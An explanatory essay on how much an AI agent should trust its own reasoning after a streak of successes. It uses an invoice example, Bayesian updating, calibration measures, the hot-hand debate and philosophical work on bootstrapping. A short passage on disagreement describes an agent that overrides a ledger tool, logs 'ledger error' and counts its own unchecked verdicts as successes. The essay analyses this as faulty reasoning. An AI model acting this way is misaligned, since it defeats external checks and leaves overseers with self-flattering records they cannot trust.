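# Should an AI agent trust its own reasoning more after a streak of successes?

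## How an agent's past results reach its next decision

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling outside programs and reading what they return. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and search documents, and a single job can run for hours. During a job, some of the agent's early answers turn out right and others wrong, and the text the model reads before its next step often includes these results. They are relevant to the agent's self-trust, which is the weight it gives its own conclusion when it decides what to believe or do.

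An agent that trusts its own reasoning too little drops a correct answer as soon as a faulty tool returns a different one, while an agent that trusts it too much overrides a tool that was right or stops consulting it. How much more an agent should trust itself after a streak of successes, if at all, depends partly on whether and how the record of those successes reaches the model.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to reconcile its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, adds up the lines, and reports a total for payment. It can also look up the invoice in the firm's ledger.

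### The loop, the context and the fixed weights

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool is any outside program the model can request, such as a search engine, a calculator or the firm's ledger. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and inputs, here the ledger lookup and an invoice number. The application around the model performs the lookup and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next step, which may be another tool call. An episode is one continuous run of this loop, from the agent's first instruction to its last action.

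A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next step. It includes the agent's instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the earlier messages, tool calls and results. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the application in a coding assistant reassembles the full context for every call to the model, and nothing persists between calls on the side that runs the model. An agent uses the same model at its fortieth step as at its first, but with a longer context.

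The model is the same because its weights do not change. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model turns the text it reads into the text it writes. Running a model uses the weights and leaves them as they were. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, write the arrangement as

a_t = π(h_t), with h_t = (s_0, a_1, o_1, …, s_t).

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on its history, which consists of the starting state, the agent's earlier actions and the resulting observations. If the policy stays constant, twenty successes can affect the twenty-first decision only by changing the part of the history that the application puts into the context. A human bookkeeper who gets twenty invoices right may also have become better at invoices, but if the twenty results are removed from an agent's context, no trace of them remains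 in the model. A forged list of twenty successes therefore has the same effect as a genuine one if the text is identical.

Stored text alone can greatly improve an agent's results. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports on an agent with frozen weights that stored verdicts on its work, along with corrections, in an external memory. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single try as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection. Developers can also train a model on its past episodes, which produces a different model for later episodes. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) studies how to move the gains from experience into the weights in this way.

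### The forms a record takes

An agent's record consists of the past answers and outcomes that appear in its context or stored notes. In the simplest case, the environment reports each outcome. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a sequence of nine programming tasks, paying $1 for correct code and deducting $1 for code that failed a test. After a correct submission, the model was told "Your submission was correct! You have earned $1." After a failure, it was told that its code had failed at least one test case. Each message then gave the model's running profit and reminded it to reflect on past successes and failures. All earlier offers, decisions, submissions and results stayed in the context. The model received no result for a task it declined, so its record covered only the tasks it had chosen to try.

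Each correct submission in that experiment is a confirmed success, meaning that something other than the agent's own judgment, in this case a set of tests, has shown a past answer to be right. Much of an ordinary episode has no such confirmation. The invoice agent may have written six totals, each followed by its own remark that the figures add up. These are self-graded successes, which only the agent has judged right. They can look much like confirmed successes in the transcript, since both consist of an answer and a sentence approving it.

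Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls it crucial that an agent gain "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as tool results or the output of running code. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a later product announcement, describes a separate grader that judges the agent's output against written criteria. The grader works in its own context so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the verdict.

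Agents also get their past results through notes and summaries, because long episodes don't fit in the context. One technique, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model itself writes the summary, so the track record is the agent's own account. Agents can also keep files to reread later. In an example from Anthropic, a Claude model playing Pokémon kept precise tallies over thousands of game steps and went back to them after its context was reset.

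Clearing old tool results to save space can remove the evidence behind an agent's past successes. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes tool-result clearing, which replaces old results with a short placeholder but keeps the record of each call and the agent's own messages. By default, it starts when the context reaches 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and spares the three most recent tool uses. For the invoice agent, this could mean that the supplier statement confirming invoice 4 disappears while the agent's comment, "total confirmed", remains. It would then be hard to tell a confirmed success from a self-graded one. He (2026) notes that an agent can call the tool again if it needs the data, but this helps only if the agent has some reason to doubt its own comment.

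Notes can remain in use after an episode ends, even by a different model. The memories in *Learning on the Job* remained useful when a different model used them, and Anthropic's managed agents have a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, pulls lessons from several agents and rewrites the stored notes. A model may therefore see a tally of successes, none of which were its own. For software projects that span several sessions, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test confirms that it works, which "keeps the progress log trustworthy".

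A past result can also affect an agent's next decision by changing which notes the model reads. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) presents a system in which each task's result changes how much weight later retrieval gives to the stored facts and skills used in that task. An earlier success may therefore influence the model without the model ever seeing it.

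### Calibration and discrimination

Judging whether a record has moved an agent's confidence in the right direction requires a standard for how sure the agent should be. Reliability is the true rate at which a source, whether agent or tool, is right on a given kind of question. Confidence is the probability the agent assigns to a particular answer being right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

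Take ten answers, of which six are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, each for half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

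The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

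ECE and AUROC can change independently. If the agent lowered its figures to 80% and 40%, its ECE would fall to zero and its AUROC would stay at 0.71. If it gave 60% to every answer, its ECE would also be zero, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5 and its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to check. Suppose instead that a streak of successes makes the agent add five points to each of its original figures. Its ECE rises to 0.20 and its AUROC stays the same. A uniform increase in confidence can improve calibration if the agent was underconfident and worsen it if the agent was overconfident, but it doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

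Measurements on real agents show the same separation. When Zhang and colleagues had agents state their confidence directly, that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions (AUROC 0.655), and on the far harder HLE (0.614). But the calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.121 on SimpleQA to 0.656 on HLE, where the agents were far too confident.

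*Last Step Matters* (2026) found overconfidence on long tasks too. Halfway through, agents' confidence averaged 77%, but they went on to succeed 31% of the time. The ECE was 0.46, equal to the gap between average confidence and success rate. The two match only when miscalibration runs in one direction, so nearly all of it was overconfidence.

A confidence figure also needs to refer to a specific event. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) scores the confidence an agent states at each step against the outcome of the whole episode. Earlier training methods scored it against the correctness of the current step. The probabilities of these two events can differ widely. An agent that processes 95% of invoices correctly, with independent errors, completes a batch of 21 without a mistake only about one time in three.

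### The twenty-first invoice

The invoice agent has now finished twenty invoices. Each time, the supplier's statement arrived after the agent had given its total, and the figures matched. All twenty are confirmed successes, and their verdicts are in the context. On the twenty-first invoice, the agent adds up the lines and gets €4,310, then calls the ledger tool, which returns €4,130. This is a conflict case, a question on which the agent's own reasoning and an outside source give different answers.

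Whether the agent should now "trust itself more" is a question about three quantities: its estimate of its own reliability on invoice totals, the weight it gives its own total when the ledger returns a different one, and how often it looks invoices up in the ledger. Any of these can change alone, so the agent can become more confident without giving the ledger's total less weight or checking it less often.

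Suppose the twenty successes raise the agent's estimate of its reliability from 90% to 95%, but the firm's instructions fix a schedule of lookups and require the agent to keep the ledger's figure in every conflict until a person has reviewed it. The agent then acts as it did before. Or suppose the estimate stays at 90%, and a notice appears in the context that last night's import scrambled some ledger entries. The agent keeps to the same lookups, but it should now give its own total more weight against the ledger's. Finally, suppose the firm starts to pay for each lookup, and the agent cuts back to one invoice in five. Its estimate of its reliability hasn't changed, and it would handle a contradiction as before, but it will find fewer of them and might have missed the one on the twenty-first invoice.

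In the programming-task experiment, the decisions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, changed much more than its stated confidence. As it built up a record of successes and failures, the share of offers it accepted fell to the ideal rate of roughly half by the fifth task, while its average stated chance of success fell much less and stayed too high. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. The models followed a fairly consistent threshold, so a modest drop in confidence pushed many offers below it. Accepting a task is different from checking an answer or settling a conflict, so the result does not carry over directly to the ledger. But it does mean that researchers can't tell what a model will do only by asking how sure it is.

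The agent can enter €4,310, accept €4,130, or check further to find out which is right. Its context shows that it was judged right twenty times, but not how often the ledger is wrong. How much should those twenty verdicts raise its estimate of its own reliability? How much should that estimate count against the ledger on this invoice? Should the agent look up the twenty-second invoice?

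## How much a run of successes should raise an agent's estimate of its own reliability

The invoice agent's twenty confirmed successes are evidence of its reliability on invoice totals, regardless of what the ledger contains. How much they should raise the agent's estimate of that reliability depends on what it had reason to believe before the first invoice and how much evidence supported that belief.

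### The beta-binomial update

Suppose the agent has a fixed but unknown reliability p, and that for a given p the result on one invoice carries no information about the next. A particular sequence of s successes and f failures then has probability p^s (1 − p)^f. To express uncertainty about p beforehand, statisticians often use a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) for two positive numbers a and b. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the results:

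p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) × p^s (1 − p)^f = p^(a+s−1) (1 − p)^(b+f−1)

The product has the same form, so the updated distribution is also a beta distribution, with a + s and b + f in place of a and b. Its mean, (a + s) / (a + b + s + f), is the probability that the next answer is right.

In effect, a and b count imaginary earlier successes and failures. Their sum is the prior strength, the number of past cases that the starting estimate is worth. With a prior strength of k, a starting estimate of m, and s successes in n cases, the update is

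new estimate = (k × m + s) / (k + n).

If a and b are both 1, the formula becomes (s + 1) / (n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After twenty successes in twenty cases, it gives 21/22, or about 0.955. The rule suits someone who knows only that success and failure are both possible. Laplace wrote that the probability of a sunrise is far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

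The invoice agent also starts with more knowledge than the rule assumes. Say that tests before release support a starting estimate of 0.90.

| Prior strength | After 20 successes | After 20 successes and 1 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 29/30 = 0.967 | 29/31 = 0.935 |
| 100 cases | 110/120 = 0.917 | 110/121 = 0.909 |
| 1,000 cases | 920/1020 = 0.902 | 920/1021 = 0.901 |

The same record can therefore justify raising the estimate by nearly seven percentage points or by almost nothing. Later successes also add less than earlier ones. With a prior worth ten cases, the first success raises the estimate by 0.009 and the twentieth by 0.001.

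Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this kind of updating outcome-based and point out that it assumes the final outcomes are completely reliable. The supplier statements are close enough to that for this example.

An agent could also use its raw success rate without a prior, but this does badly on short records. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), a system that tracks how well an agent's stored skills work, uses the beta-binomial estimate for this reason. Suppose the true reliability is 0.90 and the agent has processed five invoices. The raw rate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for an estimate that starts at 0.90 with a prior worth ten cases. If the true reliability is 0.99, the raw rate has the smaller error, 0.04 compared with 0.06. A prior helps when it is roughly right, so *Bayesian-Agent*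 describes it as no guarantee of better performance.

### How many cases the starting estimate is worth

A developer may have tested the model on many thousands of invoices before release. The prior strength should be lower than that number, because those tests took place elsewhere and this firm's invoices may be easier or harder. If it were set to the full number, twenty successes would hardly change the estimate.

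Suppose the tests have established beyond doubt that the model's average reliability across workplaces is 0.90. What remains uncertain is how far this workplace lies from the average. If reliability varies between workplaces with standard deviation σ, the matching beta distribution has

k = m(1 − m) / σ² − 1.

If the agent's reliability varies across workplaces with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, the prior is worth about 10 cases. With a standard deviation of five points, it is worth 35, and twenty successes then raise the estimate to 0.936. The prior is worth about 900 cases only if the standard deviation is about one point. More tests in the old workplaces make the estimate of the average more precise, but they don't strengthen the prior for a new workplace, which depends on how much reliability varies between workplaces.

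*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which an agent's reliability on each type of task varies around a shared average. Because the right prior is uncertain, the paper reports the range of estimates produced by a set of priors. For the invoice agent, prior strengths from 10 to 100 give estimates from 0.917 to 0.967.

Safety engineers face the same problem when a self-driving car with a clean record moves to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car moving from failure-free winter driving to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, and otherwise used the least favorable prior consistent with their assumptions. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.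 When the car also had 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raised confidence that it met its safety target from 0.844 to only 0.899. The gain was leveling off, and the assumptions linking the two seasons limited it however long the winter record grew.

For a model that was widely tested but never in this workplace, a sensible default is a prior with the weight of tens of observed cases. A much stronger prior requires evidence that reliability barely changes between workplaces like this one, while a much weaker one lets a few results move the estimate sharply. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses a prior with the weight of two cases. In its worked example, two successes raise the estimate from 0.70 to 0.85, and after one more success and a failure it is down to 0.733.

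An agent also needs to keep track of how much evidence is behind its estimate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They showed nine open-weight models either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of its counts, then added sixteen new tosses. From how far each model's estimate moved, they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model. The figure should have been 64 in both formats. Across the models and two ways of asking, it ranged from 20 to 53 for the full record and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, the figure was 58 to 67 in either format.

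The result comes from coin tosses rather than an agent's own answers, but it suggests that a note should record "starting estimate 0.90, worth 10 cases; since then 20 right of 20" rather than just "reliability about 97%". The agent also has to calculate with the counts, because counts merely stated in a summary were not reliably given the right weight.

### A streak and the same successes scattered

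If an agent has the same probability p of succeeding at each task, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of a particular sequence of s successes and f failures is p^s (1 − p)^f. This depends on the number of successes and failures but not on their order, so twenty successes in a row are the same evidence about the agent's reliability as twenty successes with failures in between, provided the total number of failures is the same.

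Suppose an agent got its first five invoices wrong and the next twenty right. With a prior equivalent to nine successes and one failure, it should estimate its reliability at 29/35, or 0.829. The estimate would be the same if the five failures were scattered through the record. If the agent counts only from the start of the streak, it leaves out those failures and gets 29/30, or 0.967. It is more likely to make this mistake when it works from a summary such as "last twenty totals all correct".

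A clean record also cannot rule out a low failure rate unless the record is long. If the failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For twenty invoices, the bound is 15% (13.9% without the approximation). An agent that gets one invoice in eight wrong would still produce a record this clean about 7% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean cases, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. *CUBICS* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, which would have to drive an impractical number of miles to rule out rare catastrophes.

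A longer perfect record justifies more confidence than a shorter one, even though the success rate is 100% in both. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) proposes approving a landing system according to the probability that its reliability exceeds a threshold such as 95%. If all levels of reliability are assumed equally likely before testing, this probability is 26% after five straight successes, 66% after twenty and 99% after a hundred.

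All these figures assume that the results are independent. If the twenty invoices came from one supplier and used one template, the agent may have solved the same problem twenty times. In the extreme case, the twenty successes count as one, and the estimate rises from 0.90 to 10/11, or about 0.909.

If tests may not be independent, a very long run of successes can eventually lower confidence in a system. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), confidence that software meets a reliability target rises with each clean test if the assessor assumes independence. If the assessor doubts independence and takes the least favorable prior, confidence rises more slowly, peaks and eventually falls toward zero. This happens because, at any fixed nonzero failure rate, a longer clean run is less likely if the tests are independent,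 whereas strongly linked tests can all succeed together. The run therefore becomes evidence that the tests were linked, and linked tests reveal little about the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that the decline doesn't occur if the software might have no faults at all, as a very simple safety system might, because this would also explain an endless clean run. That exception is very unlikely to apply to a language model that reads invoices.

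### When recent successes carry more information

An agent's reliability can also depend on something about the current episode that the agent cannot see. Suppose a scanning program turns paper invoices into text for the agent. The agent gets 95% of totals right when the scanner works properly and 60% when it drops digits. At the start of the day, the two conditions are equally likely, so the chance that the first total is right is 77.5%.

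The agent then gets five totals right. This has probability 0.95^5, or 0.774, with a working scanner and 0.60^5, or 0.078, with a faulty one. The probability that the scanner works is now 0.774 / (0.774 + 0.078), or 0.91, and the estimate for the next answer is

0.909 × 0.95 + 0.091 × 0.60 = 0.918.

The five successes raised the estimate by 14 points because they made it much more likely that the scanner was working, and the agent is much more reliable when it is. If they had come on five different days, with the scanner's condition independent from day to day, they would have been no evidence about its condition today. However long the streak lasts, the estimate can't exceed 0.95, the agent's reliability with a working scanner. A single failure after the five successes would lower the estimate sharply, to 0.794, because a failure is eight times as likely with a faulty scanner.

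Order still doesn't matter unless the scanner's condition can change during the day. The table compares a scanner that never changes with one that has a 5% chance of switching condition after each invoice.

| Results so far | Next answer, fixed condition | Next answer, 5% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Five successes | 0.918 | 0.888 |
| One failure, then five successes | 0.794 | 0.833 |
| Five successes, then one failure | 0.794 | 0.733 |

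If the scanner's condition can change between invoices, a recent streak is stronger evidence than the same successes earlier in the record, and the same is true of a recent failure. The possibility of a change also means that even an endless streak cannot raise the estimate above 0.907, because the scanner may have failed since the last invoice.

A system like this, with an unseen condition that tends to persist, is a hidden Markov model. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) fitted such models to the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which each answered benchmark questions in long continuous conversations. For Claude's reasoning questions, the chosen model had three hidden states, with success rates of 0.95, 0.66 and 0.16. Each state had a more than 93% chance of lasting to the next question. A model that ignored this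 dependence gave a narrower range for Claude's reliability, so it probably understated the uncertainty.

The evidence for the hidden states is thin, though. On results held back for testing, the three-state model did only slightly better than a one-state model, and the one-state model did best on Claude's programming tasks and GPT-5.2's reasoning questions. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It shows how to look for persistent good and bad spells but doesn't establish that they are common.

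An agent that suspects change but has no model of it can discount old cases. Before each new result, it multiplies its past counts by a number slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the twenty successes count as 8.8 cases, and an undiscounted prior worth ten cases gives an estimate of 0.947 instead of 0.967. At this factor, the record can never count as more than ten cases, so the estimate stays responsive to new results. But the agent also discounts good evidence when nothing has changed.

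Changepoint methods instead assume that reliability stays constant between abrupt shifts, and try to find the shifts. If the supplier introduced a new invoice format after the fourteenth invoice, the agent might keep its original prior and count only the six successes since, which gives an estimate of 15/16, or 0.938. A message in the context about the new format can reveal the shift before any failures occur, while results alone may reveal it only after several.

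### Easy successes and hard cases

Correctly totaling twenty one-page invoices is weak evidence that an agent can total a forty-page invoice in three currencies, partly because an agent that can't handle hard invoices is still likely to get easy ones right.

Suppose a strong agent gets 99% of easy invoices and 90% of hard ones right, a weak agent gets 98% and 50%, and the invoice agent is equally likely to be either. Its chance of getting a hard invoice right is then 0.70. Twenty easy successes multiply the odds that it is strong by (0.99/0.98)^20, or about 1.23, which raises that chance to 0.72. Five hard successes would instead multiply the odds by (0.90/0.50)^5, or about 19, and raise the chance to 0.88.

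The simplest remedy is to keep separate counts for each type of case, but many types will then have few cases or none. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents that consult other agents, instead describes each case by a list of numerical features and learns from verified results how they relate to being right. Its estimate is

Φ(μ / √(1 + v)),

where μ is a score for how strongly past results favor success, v is the uncertainty in that score, and Φ converts the result into a probability (it is the cumulative normal distribution). With a score of 1.5, a case much like earlier ones might have an uncertainty of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.92. An unfamiliar case with the same score and an uncertainty of 3 gets 0.77. The estimate moves back toward one half, its value before any evidence, so a good record on familiar invoices doesn't automatically carry over to strange ones.

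### The hot-hand debate

Psychologists and economists have argued for decades over whether a streak of successes predicts further success. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky studied the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. They had 26 college players take about 100 shots each, from distances where each player would make about half. The players made 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses in a row, a difference that was not statistically significant. The psychologists concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion, and this was the standard view for about thirty years.

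In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo found a mistake in the comparison. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and records the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head. The eight possible sequences are equally likely.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
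| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six shares average 5/12, not 1/2, even though four of the eight flips that follow a head across all the sequences are heads. The average is too low because each sequence gets equal weight, so the two heads that follow a head in HHH count no more than the single tail that follows one in THT. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that the share is too low on average for any such random sequence of three or more trials, and called the effect streak selection bias.

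For a steady 50% shooter taking 100 shots, the bias makes the hit rate after three hits look about eight percentage points lower than the rate after three misses. In the 1985 experiment, players' hit rates were on average three points higher after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias using each player's shooting rate and number of shots, and the difference rose to 13 points, which was statistically significant. They concluded that belief in the hot hand is not an illusion.

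How far this vindicates believers in the hot hand remains unsettled. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalyzed the 1985 data and found that the evidence against randomness came from one of the 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 of 18. They also showed that the shooting experiments were too small to detect plausible amounts of streakiness. The blog post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015) argues that even if the hot hand is real, two of the original findings survive the correction: fans believe in a far larger effect than exists, and people see hot hands even in random sequences.

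A model with fixed weights can't warm up or gain rhythm as a basketball player can, so if an agent has a hot hand, the cause must lie in its context or its surroundings. Earlier correct work might help with later steps, which experiments could test, or a favorable condition such as a working scanner might persist. Without a reason of this kind, an agent should treat a streak only as a count of successes.

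Some models bet as if a streak helped predict the next result. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines in the role of people with different levels of wealth. As a person of moderate wealth, it bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and about $25 after losses. The paper links this to the hot-hand fallacy, but wins are evidence about a machine's odds when the player doesn't know them, so some increase could be reasonable. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports a clearer error. After losing streaks, some model responses described independent outcomes as hot or cold.

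Streak selection bias can also mislead a developer who uses logs to check whether an agent does better after a success. Suppose an agent has a constant reliability of 90% and completes many episodes of three tasks each. If the developer calculates the success rate after a success in each episode and then averages these rates, the expected result is 86%, so the agent seems to get worse after succeeding. Pooling the results from all episodes before calculating the rate removes the bias in this example. But if reliability differs between episodes, pooling can make the agent seem to do better after a success, because the better episodes contribute more of the successes. The developer can avoid both problems by shuffling the order of results within each episode many times and checking whether the real order is unusually streaky.

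## Which successes count as evidence

The estimates so far assumed that a supplier statement had confirmed each of the invoice agent's twenty totals. Suppose instead that no statements arrived, and that after each total the agent reread its working and wrote "total confirmed". If it counted these as twenty full successes, it would still raise its estimate of its reliability from 0.90 to 0.967, even though it had learned only that it agrees with itself. Raising trust in a method by counting its own unchecked outputs as successes is called bootstrapping, and philosophers have argued since 2000 about what is wrong with it.

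### The gas gauge and the color cards

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example, a driver named Roxanne who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. In fact it does. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, and Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, both set out her reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Today the gauge reads "full".
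2. So the tank is full.
3. So today's reading was correct.
4. Every reading over the past ten days was correct in the same way.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so on this view she is justified in the first two steps, and the rest is ordinary logic and generalization. She can therefore conclude that the gauge is reliable without ever looking in the tank. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets people trust a source before they have reason to think it reliable. His later paper, *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010), describes someone testing their own color vision with cards. They reason that the first card looks red, so it is red, so their color vision worked. A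 person to whom red things always looked green could pass this test too.

Vogel's remedy was to block the last step with a rule that nobody can show a method to be reliable by applying that same method. Cohen replies with an oracle who guarantees that a certain number of correct color judgments in a row means reliable color vision. Reliability then follows deductively from that guarantee and a clean record, which Vogel's remedy was meant to still accept. Vogel would have to say that people can be justified in believing some premises but not what plainly follows from them. Cohen thinks the problem starts much earlier, because it's hard to see how the cards could justify even the belief that color vision worked once.

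Barnett thinks the mistake is in step 2. On this view, people are justified in trusting a source only if they already have reason to think it reliable, so Roxanne goes wrong on the first day and no special ban on circular reasoning is needed. Anyone who accepts step 2 has to reject a later step, which is awkward because Roxanne would then be entitled to believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the reading was correct.

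Titelbaum offers a different test, which is easier to apply to an agent. An investigation supports a claim only if it could also have counted against it. In one of his stories, a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man orders him to recount his conquests truthfully, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear convincing stories either way, so he learns nothing from them, even if they are all true. Roxanne's ten days are like this, since she knew beforehand that she would find every reading correct.

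Some philosophers accept part of what Roxanne does. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to skepticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that if a source can give knowledge only to people who already know it is reliable, they need some way of finding that out first. *Easy knowledge* (2005) allows knowledge from an unvetted source, combined with self-knowledge, to give inductive support for the source's reliability. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reject a blanket ban and argue that modest restrictions are enough to stop cases like Roxanne's. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds the attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge inadequate.

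The invoice agent doesn't face the serious skeptical threat that a person faces when trying to vindicate all their senses at once. Tests before release already support a starting estimate of 0.90, and supplier statements can provide more evidence. The remaining question is whether self-graded successes can raise that estimate. Cohen discusses a similar case from Jonathan Weisberg, in which Starla knows that a newspaper is reliable, reads its first sentence, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident in the second. Cohen agrees with Weisberg that even this small increase is unjustified. Starla knew before opening the paper that the first sentence was probably true, and she learned only its content by reading it. Similarly, the invoice agent learns that its total is €4,310, which is no evidence that its totals are usually right.

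### Counting disagreements as the other side's mistakes

An agent can also bootstrap by comparing itself with someone else. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who consider each other equally good judges of horse races. They judge many races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. If the disagreements were independent, after twenty of them she should be 95% sure that she had been right in most, and after a hundred she should be almost certain. She would conclude that she was the better judge without having learned who was right about any race. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that she should have been only 50% confident of being right in each disagreement.

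The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it entered its own total in ten conflicts with the ledger, noted "ledger error" each time, and later counted those notes as ten errors by the ledger. Each conflict shows only that the agent, the ledger, or both were wrong. If anything, frequent conflicts are a reason to trust both less, because two reliable sources seldom disagree. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, points out that reasoning like the invoice agent's would let an agent dismiss every warning about its own reliability.

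Simulations suggest that judging a source by one's own beliefs helps little, even when the rule for doing so looks sensible. Von Sydow and colleagues describe simulated agents that received ten pieces of evidence from a source of unknown reliability. Some adjusted their trust in the source according to how well its evidence matched what they already believed, while others kept their trust fixed. The two groups ended up about equally accurate, but when the source was quite reliable, the agents that adjusted their trust did slightly worse on average. They did somewhat better when they started with accurate prior knowledge. In networks where agents also talked to each other, adjusting trust could lock groups into opposite beliefs, because agents came to treat contrary reports as evidence for their own side.

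### The Independence principle and its critics

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a principle called Independence to rule out such reasoning. Under this principle, when people decide how much another person's opinion on a question should change their own, they should judge that person's credentials without relying on the reasoning behind their own answer. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a roomful of experts on the grounds that the experts deny something true.

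Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good track records, confirmed by calculator, work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The one who got $43 should become much less confident, and she shouldn't dismiss her friend's answer by arguing that the correct share is $43. Christensen adds that she would have reason for more confidence if a reliable friend also got $43, but not from reflecting that she got $43 herself. This bears directly on self-grading, because her own reaction to the figures can't serve as a check on itself.

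Thomas Kelly objects that the principle throws evidence away. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability for some claim. One person concludes 20%, an equally able colleague misreads the evidence and concludes 80%, and they compromise at 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly must move as far as the one who misread it. Christensen answers that the disagreement is only one piece of evidence. It pushes both toward 50%, but the colleague is still misjudging the original evidence, so the two are not equally rational even when they reach the same number.

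Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa describe a harder case. A diner works out the bill on paper, checks her work, and repeats the calculation several times on a good calculator, getting $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says it's $45. Most people think the diner should stay confident. But her only reason for doubting her friend seems to be her own calculation, which Independence requires her to set aside.

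Christensen replies that she can rely on facts about how she reached her answer without relying on the answer itself. Two people who really use such careful methods almost never get different results, so something odd has happened. Perhaps one of them is joking or not really working out the answer. She can rule this out for herself more easily than for her friend, and she could have planned this reasoning before seeing the bill.

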